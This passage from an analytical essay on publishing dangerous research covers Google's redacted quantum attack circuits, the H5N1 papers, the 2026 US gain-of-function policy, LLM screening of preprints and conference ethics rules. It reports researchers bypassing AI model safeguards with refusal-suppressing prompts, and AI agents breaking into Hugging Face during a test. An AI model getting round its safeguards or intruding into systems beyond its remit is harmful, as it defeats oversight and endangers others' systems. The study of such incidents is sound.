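Trail of Bits found bugs in that program and, on 17 April, published a forged proof for a circuit that supposedly needed none of the most demanding operations, of which Google's circuits needed at least two million. Nobody could have told from the proof alone that it was forged. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims, and Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs shift trust from scientific experts to software and the people who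 write it. It could find the bugs only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it.

This method would not have suited the worm paper. A zero-knowledge proof needs a test that a program can run from start to finish, and generating the proof takes far more computing than running the test. A week of activity on 33 machines is too much to prove this way, but the invented team could try the method on a smaller claim, such as that it has a file that crashes the old image application but not the patched one. According to Babbush and colleagues, earlier researchers had tested such proofs on software flaws, but seemingly only on flaws that someone had already reported.

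### How long the secret lasted

In early April, a participant in the forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) admitted to being usually "quite doubtful" about attacks whose details are withheld, but gave some weight to the well-known names on Google's paper. Two months later, readers no longer had to rely on names:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Google announces its circuits and the proof |
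| 1 June | A French researcher publishes circuits of similar size |
| 26 July | The best circuit in an open contest scores half as much as Google's, where lower is better |

Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, described the June circuits in full and released the code. The circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but slightly fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. For anyone who doubted Google's estimate, the circuits are better evidence than the proof, because other researchers can check them for mistakes.

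Gidney (2026), who co-wrote Google's paper, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* why the secret did not last. He had not expected it to last the year. Four months before the announcement, his team had published the key technique in a paper on a different problem, and Schrottenloher worked out the connection. A team that redacts a paper therefore has to check what its earlier papers reveal.

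Gidney also thinks the announcement itself helped, because it drew attention to the problem and people who know a solution exists don't have to wonder whether they are wasting their time. The timing fits, since nobody had published a match in the four months before the announcement, and someone did within two months after it. But this is a single case, and Schrottenloher might have needed six months anyway. Gidney adds that when you announce that you have a secret, criminals learn whom to threaten for it.

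In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow Google's example. Gidney now disagrees and concludes that "We should just publish openly."

GPT-2 took longer to be copied, with two students publishing a full-size version after about six months. Neither delay can be treated as typical, because people hear less about withheld methods that nobody tried to copy.

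Whether two months is long enough depends on how long the repair takes. That would protect most users of a browser that updates itself, but Google's own plan for replacing vulnerable cryptography runs until 2029. Nobody can yet run the circuits, so Schrottenloher's paper did not put anyone in immediate danger. The secrecy therefore probably made little difference to attackers, but for two months readers had to rely on a proof whose checking program was at first faulty.

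### Can AI fill in what is missing?

The July result came from a contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a public circuit for point addition. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that the score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of resource-intensive operations, fell from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion. Google's score was 2.993 billion. The contest set a slightly simpler task than the real attack requires, but a version adapted to the attack scored about 1.96 billion, a third less than Google's. The comparison is still inexact because the teams count differently. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both papers.

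The contest is only partial evidence that AI can reconstruct what a paper leaves out. People guided the agents, and by July everyone in the contest could study Schrottenloher's circuits. The agents could also immediately measure whether a change had improved the score. Nobody gave an agent only Google's announcement and asked it to find the circuits.

Attackers get similarly quick feedback when they test an exploit. The redactions in the worm paper may also become less effective as open-weight models improve. Guan and colleagues needed an elaborate harness partly because their model was small and made many mistakes. A stronger model might work with a simpler harness, though it would probably need more computing power than most victims' machines have.

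A team can test its redactions before relying on them. It could give the edited paper to skilled colleagues who have not seen the removed material, let them use current AI models, and see how much they can rebuild in an isolated laboratory. If they recover the missing parts within days, the cuts withhold information from readers without hindering attackers much. For something as dangerous as a worm, the team should test only a harmless component, because a successful rebuild would create a second worm to contain.

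The team should also ask independent experts whether the edited paper convinces them. If the experts need a detail that is too dangerous to publish, the team can show it to them in confidence or let them run the code under supervision. The experts could then report publicly whether they got the same result. Other readers would still have to trust the experts and whoever chose them, but would no longer depend only on the team.

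## How are dangerous pathogen experiments reviewed, and what carries over to computer security?

In 2011, biologists argued about whether to redact papers by two teams that had made a dangerous bird flu virus spread through the air. The US government has since moved most of its scrutiny from finished papers to proposed experiments.

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people and does not pass easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could cause a pandemic. Each team altered the virus until it could travel through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties.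 GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, cites the argument that the work identified the types of mutation that could let H5N1 become airborne in nature.

Fouchier described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. By then he had submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka had submitted his to Nature. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, unanimously asked both journals to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not order the cuts, but the journals were willing to make them if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers who needed them.

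Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments in January 2012. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that they could not set up restricted access quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air did not die, which many people who read the press reports had not realised. On 30 March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

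The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that sending his paper abroad was an export of sensitive technology and needed a licence. He applied under protest and got the licence in April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, but in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without settling whether export law should apply to such papers.

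### Why the review came too late

When the board first read the papers, it was too late to ask for a safer experiment because the altered viruses already existed in two laboratories. The board could still ask for cuts to the papers, but cuts would not prevent an accidental release. Other flu researchers also knew from the Malta conference that an airborne version was possible. Gidney thinks a similar kind of hint helped others match Google's secret circuits.

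A reviewer could have raised the problem before the work began, because US government grants helped pay for both projects and the researchers set out to study airborne spread.

Some dangerous results are hard to foresee. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile produced a mousepox strain that overcame vaccination. GAO notes fears that terrorists might use the same techniques on smallpox. A review of the proposal would probably have missed this risk, because nobody was trying to make a deadlier virus. Reviewers therefore also need to hear about surprising results while the work is under way.

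### Fifteen years of American rules

The first US policy on such research appeared on 29 March 2012, the day before the board's second votes. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, trace the idea back to a 2004 report by the National Research Council, which recommended reviewing "experiments of concern". The government has changed the rules several times since 2012:

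| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal agencies check the research they fund for dual-use risks |
| 2014 | Universities and other institutions set up their own review committees for work with 15 named agents and toxins |
| 2017 | Guidance tells departments to review, before funding it, work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| 2024 | A new policy combines the earlier rules and widens them, but the president orders its replacement the day before it takes effect in May 2025 |
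| 2026 | A policy based on consequences replaces all of these and bans federal funding for the most dangerous work |

From late 2014 until the end of 2017, the government also paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more transmissible or more harmful.

A list of agents is easy to apply because it is clear whether a laboratory works with anthrax. But the list misses unlisted microbes that an experiment makes dangerous, and it creates paperwork for harmless work on listed ones.

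### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to any biological agent. It names seven outcomes of concern. The right-hand column below is not part of the policy, but shows what each might correspond to in computer security:

| Outcome for the biological agent | Rough counterpart in security |
|---|---|
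| It does more harm | Malware that destroys data instead of copying it |
| It overcomes immunity or a vaccine | An attack that still works on patched machines |
| It resists treatment or escapes detection | Malware that antivirus software cannot find or remove |
| It survives longer or spreads more easily | A program that copies itself between computers |
| It infects new species or tissues | An exploit adapted to more kinds of device |
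| Its hosts become more susceptible | A tool that switches off a computer's protections |
| An extinct or eradicated agent exists again | An old worm rebuilt to work on current systems |

Under the policy, an experiment is "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of these outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples of such consequences include a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle and lost farm trade. The consequences may also include an information hazard, so a result can count as dangerous because of what readers might do with it.

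Federal agencies may not fund such research. If an experiment only has the potential for one of the outcomes, they may fund it after reviewers confirm that it falls outside the banned category. An experiment has this potential if experts would generally expect the outcome with more than a trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Under the policy, benefits such as new medicines should also count, but it does not specify how large a benefit would be enough.

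### Who has to sign, and who checks

The lead researcher on every life-science proposal for federal funding must state in writing whether the work is in either category. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the researcher thinks the work may fall into either category, an institutional committee of at least five people helps weigh its risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the agency.

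If the agency is considering funding the work, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot cross the policy's threshold. A single review body for the whole government then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, or within 30 for urgent cases. The policy calls this body an "independent third party", but it is independent only of the researchers and of any one agency, since the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials.

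After a grant is awarded, the institution's committee reviews each approved project at least once a year. If the work may have entered the banned category, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. This rule suits cases like the mousepox experiment, where the danger became apparent only during the work.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work was not dangerous. Without these audits, anyone could avoid a review by making a false statement. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant terms will also link compliance to the US law on false claims for government money.

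The policy is much less strict about publication. Under it, authors should describe their precautions in the cover letter only if the journal wants this, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. A project's risk plan can include warning the publisher before submission. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the US agency for health emergencies, adds that the government does not intend to impede publication.

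Purely computational work is outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. A team may therefore train an AI model that designs new viruses, but the policy applies when someone proposes to make one of the designs in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor AI in biology. The exemption still leaves a gap if a model's designs are themselves dangerous, because anyone who downloads them can take them to a laboratory that gets no federal money.

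### A long pause and two sets of deadlines

President Trump ordered the new rules in May 2025, and Reason (2025) reports that the White House promised them within a few months. They took more than 14 months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, suspended projects that might be affected. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese republication of a science magazine's article, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

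In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that these projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the pause in early September. The review body was due to be created by October, and agencies' guidance was due by mid-November. However, one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days for their guidance and another part gives them 180, so an agency that missed the November deadline could say it had until January.

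In August, NIH (2026) asked for comments on a draft biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards and replace older guidelines on genetic experiments. The draft does not supply the missing instructions for the July policy.

### Supporters and critics

ASPR argues that one clear standard will replace several complex and subjective ones and make everyone involved accountable. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the first explicit ban on this research.

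The American Society for Microbiology replied that the categories are so broad that stopping the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government wants to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

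Marc Lipsitch of Stanford University has long wanted stricter controls, so his doubts about the policy are harder to attribute to professional self-interest. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says that possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The government's 2025 pause was broad enough to include tuberculosis projects, though critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Even a temporary pause can end a young scientist's project.

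The two sides also disagree about how useful the banned experiments are. GAO interviewed eight experts, and seven said that such work had advanced knowledge of pathogens. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One of the sceptics said that developers respond to diseases found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a laboratory-made strain will ever appear there.

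### How well do the reviews work?

The best record of earlier reviews covers only four projects. GAO reports that NIH referred them from 2018 to July 2025 for the special review of enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Three became eligible for funding after changes or the removal of some experiments, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, reviewers recommended ways to lower the risk and raise the benefit, but found no safer method that would answer the same question. Reviewers could still change these experiments, unlike the ones on H5N1.

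Four referrals in about seven years may mean that such experiments are rare, or that officials missed some. NIH was supporting 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the agents listed in the dual-use rules, though most work on a listed agent does not make it more dangerous. In 2023 GAO recommended standard terms for deciding which proposals to refer, but the health department had not adopted them by December 2025.

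Accident records do not show whether the reviews prevented any accidents, because there are no agreed cases to count before or after a rule took effect. None of GAO's sources identified an outbreak that definitely came from gain-of-function research, though one of its eight experts blamed such research for Covid-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt" and another thought a laboratory accident was possible.

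Consistency between reviewers would be much easier to test. A funder could send the same 20 proposals to several committees and compare the answers, but the available evidence is indirect. Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. Participants complained of unclear terms in that year's policy and expected two institutions to apply the same rule differently. This is informed opinion rather than a measurement, because the organisers had invited the participants and the policy was not yet in force. In the H5N1 votes, which were a real decision, 18 specialists split two to one over a single paper.

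There is no reliable figure for how many manuscripts journals flag or refuse on security grounds, because journals rarely publish it. A low number would also be hard to interpret, since authors may remove a risky passage before they submit. Between 2017 and 2019, some journals tried a form that asked authors about oversight of dual-use research. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that authors answered in a free-text box, which did not capture how anyone had assessed the risk. Authors can also avoid a strict journal by posting a preprint, a paper made public before peer review.

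### Can a language model screen preprints?

Sharma and colleagues tested automatic screening on 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter searched for names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, and kept 2,361 papers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work made a pathogen more harmful or gave details of how to modify one. The researchers ran the model three times on each paper, changing the order of the criteria, and flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

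The model flagged 232 papers, or 23.2% of those it scored. The keyword filter had already selected the scored papers as the most suspicious. If the model flagged the other 1,361 at the same rate, the whole procedure would flag about 550 papers, or 1% of the total. Over two years, that is about five a week, few enough for a small panel of experts to read.

The researchers do not know how many of the flags were right, because people did not check them on a large scale. One flagged preprint was about how bat coronaviruses might spread to humans, which is ordinary public health research. As a control, the researchers scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the filter had rejected and 500 random preprints, mostly from outside biology. Both groups scored close to zero. The model can therefore tell papers on pathogens from other papers, but telling a dangerous pathogen paper from a useful one is much harder.

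The scores were also unstable. The researchers measured agreement between the three runs with a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A common standard is at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.8 on none. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33, on whether an abstract described how to make or obtain an agent, which is one of the things a security reviewer would most want to know.

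Changing the model made a bigger difference. An open-weight model gave the screened papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. A fixed cut-off of 3 would therefore flag very different numbers of papers depending on which model a server used. The paper also labels its criteria inconsistently. It describes the fourth as the range of hosts a pathogen can infect in one passage and as transmissibility in another, so readers cannot be sure which danger some of the reliability figures refer to.

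Such a screen could help preprint servers choose which papers a person should read before they are posted, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting papers automatically. It also checks only the abstract, while the dangerous details are usually in the methods or the code. Sharma and colleagues propose publishing summaries openly and controlling access to the riskiest methods, similar to the arrangement for the Toronto worm.

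Security papers would be harder to screen this way. Nearly every paper on attacks mentions exploits and malware, so a keyword filter would flag most of them. Screening at publication would also come as late as the H5N1 board's review did.

### How the two fields differ

Biology's rules reflect conditions that security research mostly does not share:

| | Pathogen experiments | Security research |
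|---|---|---|
| Materials and cost | Samples, a secure laboratory and trained staff | A computer; Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each |
| Speed of defence | About 11 months for the first Covid-19 vaccines, an exceptionally fast case | Often days or weeks for a patch, though some devices wait for years |
| Speed of copying | Usually weeks or months of skilled work, even with the full method | Seconds for code, and sometimes hours for an exploit made from a patch |
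| Number of actors | Relatively few well-equipped laboratories | Companies, universities, hobbyists, criminals and states |
| Worst case | A pandemic that kills millions | NotPetya, the costliest worm of 2017, did roughly $10 billion of damage; Halstead and Righetti think a hypothetical worst-case worm that year could have done around $100 billion |
| Public funding | Pays for much of the work | Companies and individuals pay for much of it |

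Biology justifies much more caution than computer security because its worst cases are worse. A review that delays a hundred useful flu studies by three months might be worthwhile if it prevents one pandemic. Delaying a hundred reports of software flaws by three months would leave many systems open to attack, and few of those reports could have contributed to a disaster.

A software flaw also differs from an altered virus in that it already exists when a researcher finds it, and attackers may find it too. The altered virus may never have arisen without the experiment. H5N1 does keep changing in nature, so Fouchier and Kawaoka were partly studying an existing threat, but they also created a new one. In this respect, reporting a flaw is more like finding a dangerous virus in a market than making one in a laboratory, though building a new attack agent is closer to making one.

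Security experiments used to be relatively safe to run, because an exploit does nothing until somebody uses it on a target. AI agents have changed this. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had published anything about it, and the Toronto team had to contain a worm that could rewrite itself. Reviewers of such work need to ask how the researchers will contain the experiment, as biologists already do.

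### What security research could borrow

Reviewing research before it begins is the practice that carries over best to computer security. The hypothetical team could have shown a colleague a two-page plan for its program before writing any code. The colleague might have asked whether patches from ten years ago would answer the research question as well as current ones, or whether the program needed to produce working exploits at all. Such changes are easy to make at the start. Once the program exists, somebody can steal or leak it, and the team will be more reluctant to change something it has spent months building.

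The duty to stop and report also carries over, especially to AI. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, so a review of the training plan might have missed this ability, much as a review would have missed the mousepox result. A developer could agree in advance which test results will halt the work and who must be told about them within a day. OpenAI did something similar when it restricted work on Astra before knowing whether the model had reached its highest threshold.

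Random checks would be easy to copy. A university or conference could examine one in ten projects whose authors reported no risk of misuse. This would show how often authors overlook a danger, which nobody knows for security research.

Lists of dangerous pathogens do not transfer well to computer security. Smallpox is as dangerous as it was 50 years ago, but a list of dangerous software flaws would be out of date within weeks, and a list of tools would miss new ones. A short list of targets might last longer, because power stations, medical devices and systems with more than ten million users will still matter next year. A project that attacks one of these targets could automatically get a closer review.

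Defining danger by outcome avoids having to update lists, but it is too broad on its own. Most attack research would match at least one of the seven outcomes in the table. Reviewers would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the condition about serious consequences to separate dangerous research from the rest, and biologists already complain that this condition is vague. Security reviewers could make it more precise with criteria such as how many machines an attack could reach and whether it spreads without help.

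A 90-day review is also far too slow for a newly found flaw, since it would use up the whole deadline Project Zero gives vendors before the vendor heard about the flaw. Reviewers would have to exempt private reports to maintainers and concentrate on reusable tools, self-spreading code and AI agents. A general ban on such research also makes little sense, because criminals would ignore it and defenders would lose the people who find flaws first.

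### Who could enforce it?

The American rules work mainly through grants, which leaves gaps even in biology. Institutions that take federal life-science money must look at all their life-science research and report potentially dangerous work that other funders pay for. Companies without federal money are only encouraged to do the same. Participants in a workshop run by Gillum and colleagues feared that research would move to places with less regulation.

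U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a permanent Life Sciences Research Security Board. GAO describes the board's purpose as reviewing and approving federal funding for high-risk work, so the bill would make the reviewers more independent but would not cover private laboratories. A working group is considering how to cover those laboratories, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

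Security research would escape a funding rule more easily than pathogen research would. Utku Sen needed no grant to write Hidden Tear, and companies pay for most of the work on the strongest AI models. But some funders of AI research have tried such a rule on a small scale. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, for example, has held back grant money until applicants described the possible harms to society and a panel discussed their plans with them. This applies only to academics who want the grant, and it works because the panel meets them before they have results to protect.

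AI companies could apply similar pressure to some researchers outside universities. They already switch off safeguards for approved users, and could require an independent review of the project first, at least for tools that attack many targets. This would only give researchers a reason to comply if they need the best commercial models, since others could do the work with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

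## Can authors judge their own work, and who else could decide?

Funders and AI companies can restrict research by withholding grants or models, but much security research needs neither, so its authors usually decide for themselves what to publish. They understand the work better than anyone else, but they have spent months on it and need publications for their careers.

### What a self-assessment asks

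The usual starting point is the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It has four principles:

- Beneficence means weighing likely harms against benefits and reducing the harms.
- Respect for persons means honouring people's rights and choices, for example by asking for their consent.
- Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gets the benefits.
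- Respect for law and public interest covers legal duties and openness about what the researchers did.

For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors had to list everyone the research or its publication might affect, now or later, including society at large and the research team. They also had to describe the possible harms, the steps they had taken to reduce them and the harms that remained. Harm includes violating someone's rights, even if nobody loses money or gets hurt.

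The appendix also had to explain both the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it. The invented team might have good reasons to build its program in a closed laboratory, where it could learn how much a patch reveals to attackers, but those reasons would not justify giving the code to everyone. USENIX tells authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

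The principles can conflict. Testing a million strangers' computers for a flaw might prevent more harm than it causes, but it would still violate the owners' rights. In such cases USENIX asks authors to explain which principle they followed and why.

Under the rules, authors also should not decide first and then look for arguments to support the decision. They cannot rely on a similar earlier paper either, because the benefit may be smaller the second time. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how others could avoid it.

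USENIX has made its ethics requirements stricter. In 2025 it required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but did not require them to follow its guidelines precisely. In 2026 they had to analyse the effects on each group of people or justify using another method.

A form like this helps most when authors have overlooked a danger, which *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests may be common. It helps less when they have noticed the danger but want to publish anyway, because they fill in the form themselves.

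### Rules at other conferences

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences:

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of harms and benefits | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
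| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule |
| EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

"Conditional" means that a conference encourages the item without requiring it, or requires it only for some papers. All six conferences can reject a paper that handles ethics badly. None specifically requires every paper to discuss misuse, the main danger of an offensive tool, although NDSS tells authors to anticipate the negative consequences of publishing. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS explain their expectations in only one or two sentences.

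Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. When USENIX made the ethics section mandatory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their rules every year. Others described how people get around the rules. Two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having an AI model write the section.

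The interviews can't show how common this is, since the researchers chose a small group and people interested in ethics were probably more willing to take part. But they show that a completed section is weak evidence that anyone thought about the risks.

### Earlier proposals in AI research

AI researchers had already tried something similar in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the statement with checklist questions. Happe and Cito cite a study of the 2020 statements to support their view that an ethics rule alone does not make people deal with harm.

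The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies and universities, published six recommendations in 2021. It wanted authors to report the likely consequences of their work, and research leaders to consider these before a project was finished. It also wanted conferences to review the riskiest papers separately, and leaders to praise researchers who identified dangers. Without that praise, admitting a danger may only make a paper harder to publish.

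The American government drafted guidance for developers of large AI models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets out seven objectives. Developers should identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose how they did this. The draft covers only the additional risk a model creates, so it requires the same comparison as an estimate of uplift. It also warns that testers may be unable to imitate a real attacker's time, resources and expertise.

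The guidance is voluntary and seems to have remained a draft. The institute belonged to the standards agency NIST, whose *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the draft's status from that date as "processing consultation". A March 2026 update to Werner's (2024) article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* still called it a draft.

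### What 54 papers on attack agents reported

The best evidence on how authors assess their own work is the 2026 revision of Happe and Cito's audit of papers on attack agents. They kept 35 of the 215 papers they found in a database of academic publications, then added 19 from papers that cited two influential early studies. A paper qualified only if its main contribution was an agent that the researchers had built and tested. They left out papers on programs that only generate exploits, so the invented team's paper would not have qualified.

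Happe and Cito rated each paper on 11 aspects of ethics, such as whether it mentioned misuse or gave advice to defenders. Happe did the first rating and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then rated the papers using the same instructions, and the two researchers settled every disagreement.

| What the paper reported | Share of 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protection against accidents during the experiment | 91% |
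| Some discussion of ethics | 68% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 57% |
| Both harms and benefits | 44% |
| Public release of the code | 39% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 7% |

Researchers nearly always protected their own laboratory, for instance by running the agent on isolated machines. These precautions do not protect other people once the agent is public, because anyone who downloads it can run it elsewhere.

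The 15% is eight papers. Four counted because their authors withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons, and the other four gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general advice such as "keep systems updated" raises the share to about a third. General advice may be enough for many of these papers, since most of the agents used known attacks.

Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, 24 reported no concrete countermeasure, and 15 of those offered no general advice either. Authors who released their code or prompts were more likely to mention misuse than those who did not (70% versus 44%), perhaps because authors who publish a tool feel more obliged to discuss what others might do with it.

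In nine of the papers, researchers bypassed an AI model's safeguards, and none reported telling the company that made the model. Happe and Cito started from two early studies, one of them their own, and they acknowledge that both used prompts to suppress refusals. So researchers who now study the problem treated such a bypass as routine a few years earlier.

The audit measures what papers report, which may differ from what researchers did. For example, some teams that didn't mention whether their code was available may have withheld it for safety. In a very generous estimate, Happe and Cito counted every unreleased agent and all general advice as a countermeasure, which raised the share of papers with one to 70%. The true share is probably between 15% and 70%, but the papers don't contain enough information to narrow the range.

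Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules, so the audit mainly shows what authors did without them. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much. An author can satisfy many of them by describing possible harms, and a test in an isolated laboratory seldom requires an ethics review. If the agent finds no new flaw, the authors have nothing to report to a vendor. Repeating the audit on papers submitted under the new rules could test this prediction.

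### A checklist for attack research

Happe and Cito turned the conference rules into a checklist and added some items for AI agents. The invented team could use most of it:

| What to include, in a titled ethics section | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| The groups affected | The application's maker, users without the patch, professional testers and the owners of other software the program could attack |
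| Harms, benefits and the reasons for continuing and publishing | The method shows vendors how much their patches reveal, but criminals could use it before users update |
| Harms that the team has reduced and those that remain | Tests ran on isolated machines, but a skilled programmer could rebuild the program from the paper |
| Concrete examples of misuse | A criminal runs the program on each month's patches and attacks companies that update slowly |
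| The effect of better AI models | A stronger model could complete attacks that now stop at a crash, so the team will repeat its tests |
| An ethics board's opinion, if the tests involve people, other people's systems or the public internet | The tests involved none of these |
| Reports of new flaws to vendors, and of bypassed safeguards to AI companies | The team reported two new flaws and a prompt that made a model ignore its restrictions |
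| Advice for defenders | Install updates automatically and block image files with impossible sizes |

The item on future models is useful because an assessment can become outdated even if the code does not change. "Criminals could use it" is true of almost any offensive tool, so the checklist would be stronger if it required numbers, such as a measured success rate and a cost per attack, that let a reviewer compare the program with existing ones.

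No checklist can make authors seek advice they don't want. The Toronto worm team, for example, consulted government bodies, but nothing on this list would have required it to do so.

### Ten careful teams and one mistake

Even honest and competent authors can produce a bad outcome if each team decides alone. Suppose ten teams independently build the same program. Releasing it would do more harm than good, but each team has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

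Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The most optimistic team in the example makes the decision for everyone, because one release is enough to make the work public. This happens even though nobody is selfish or unusually careless.

For N teams that each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance of a release is:

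P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each team's chance of releasing the program, p, is 10%, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% with five teams and 88% with twenty. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, p depends on how harmful the release would be. Each team estimates the value of a release with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero (a standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error), each team has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that at least one team releases the program is then about 50% with four teams and 82% with ten.

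If the true value is three standard deviations below zero, the chance that any of ten teams would publish is only about 1%. The curse is therefore strongest for moderately harmful results, where a sensible person could easily make the wrong choice. A disastrous result is less likely to be published by mistake, provided that the teams can see how bad it is. They might not see this if the disaster is rare, like the one in the invented team's damage estimate.

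Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, The Progressive, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Something similar happened with GPT-2 in 2019, when one student held back his copy of the model but two others published theirs. The release shows how one group can decide for everyone, but it did no visible harm, so it doesn't show that the group chose wrongly.

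### What the teams could do about it

The teams could share their evidence before anyone publishes. If nine teams noticed a danger that the tenth missed, a conversation might be enough. This is harder when the teams don't know about each other, or when describing the result would give away the secret.

They could also agree to follow a majority vote. In the example with ten teams, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is about 0.015%, compared with a 65% chance that at least one does when each team acts alone. Bostrom and colleagues cite a real agreement to act together, though it was reached by consensus rather than a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines.

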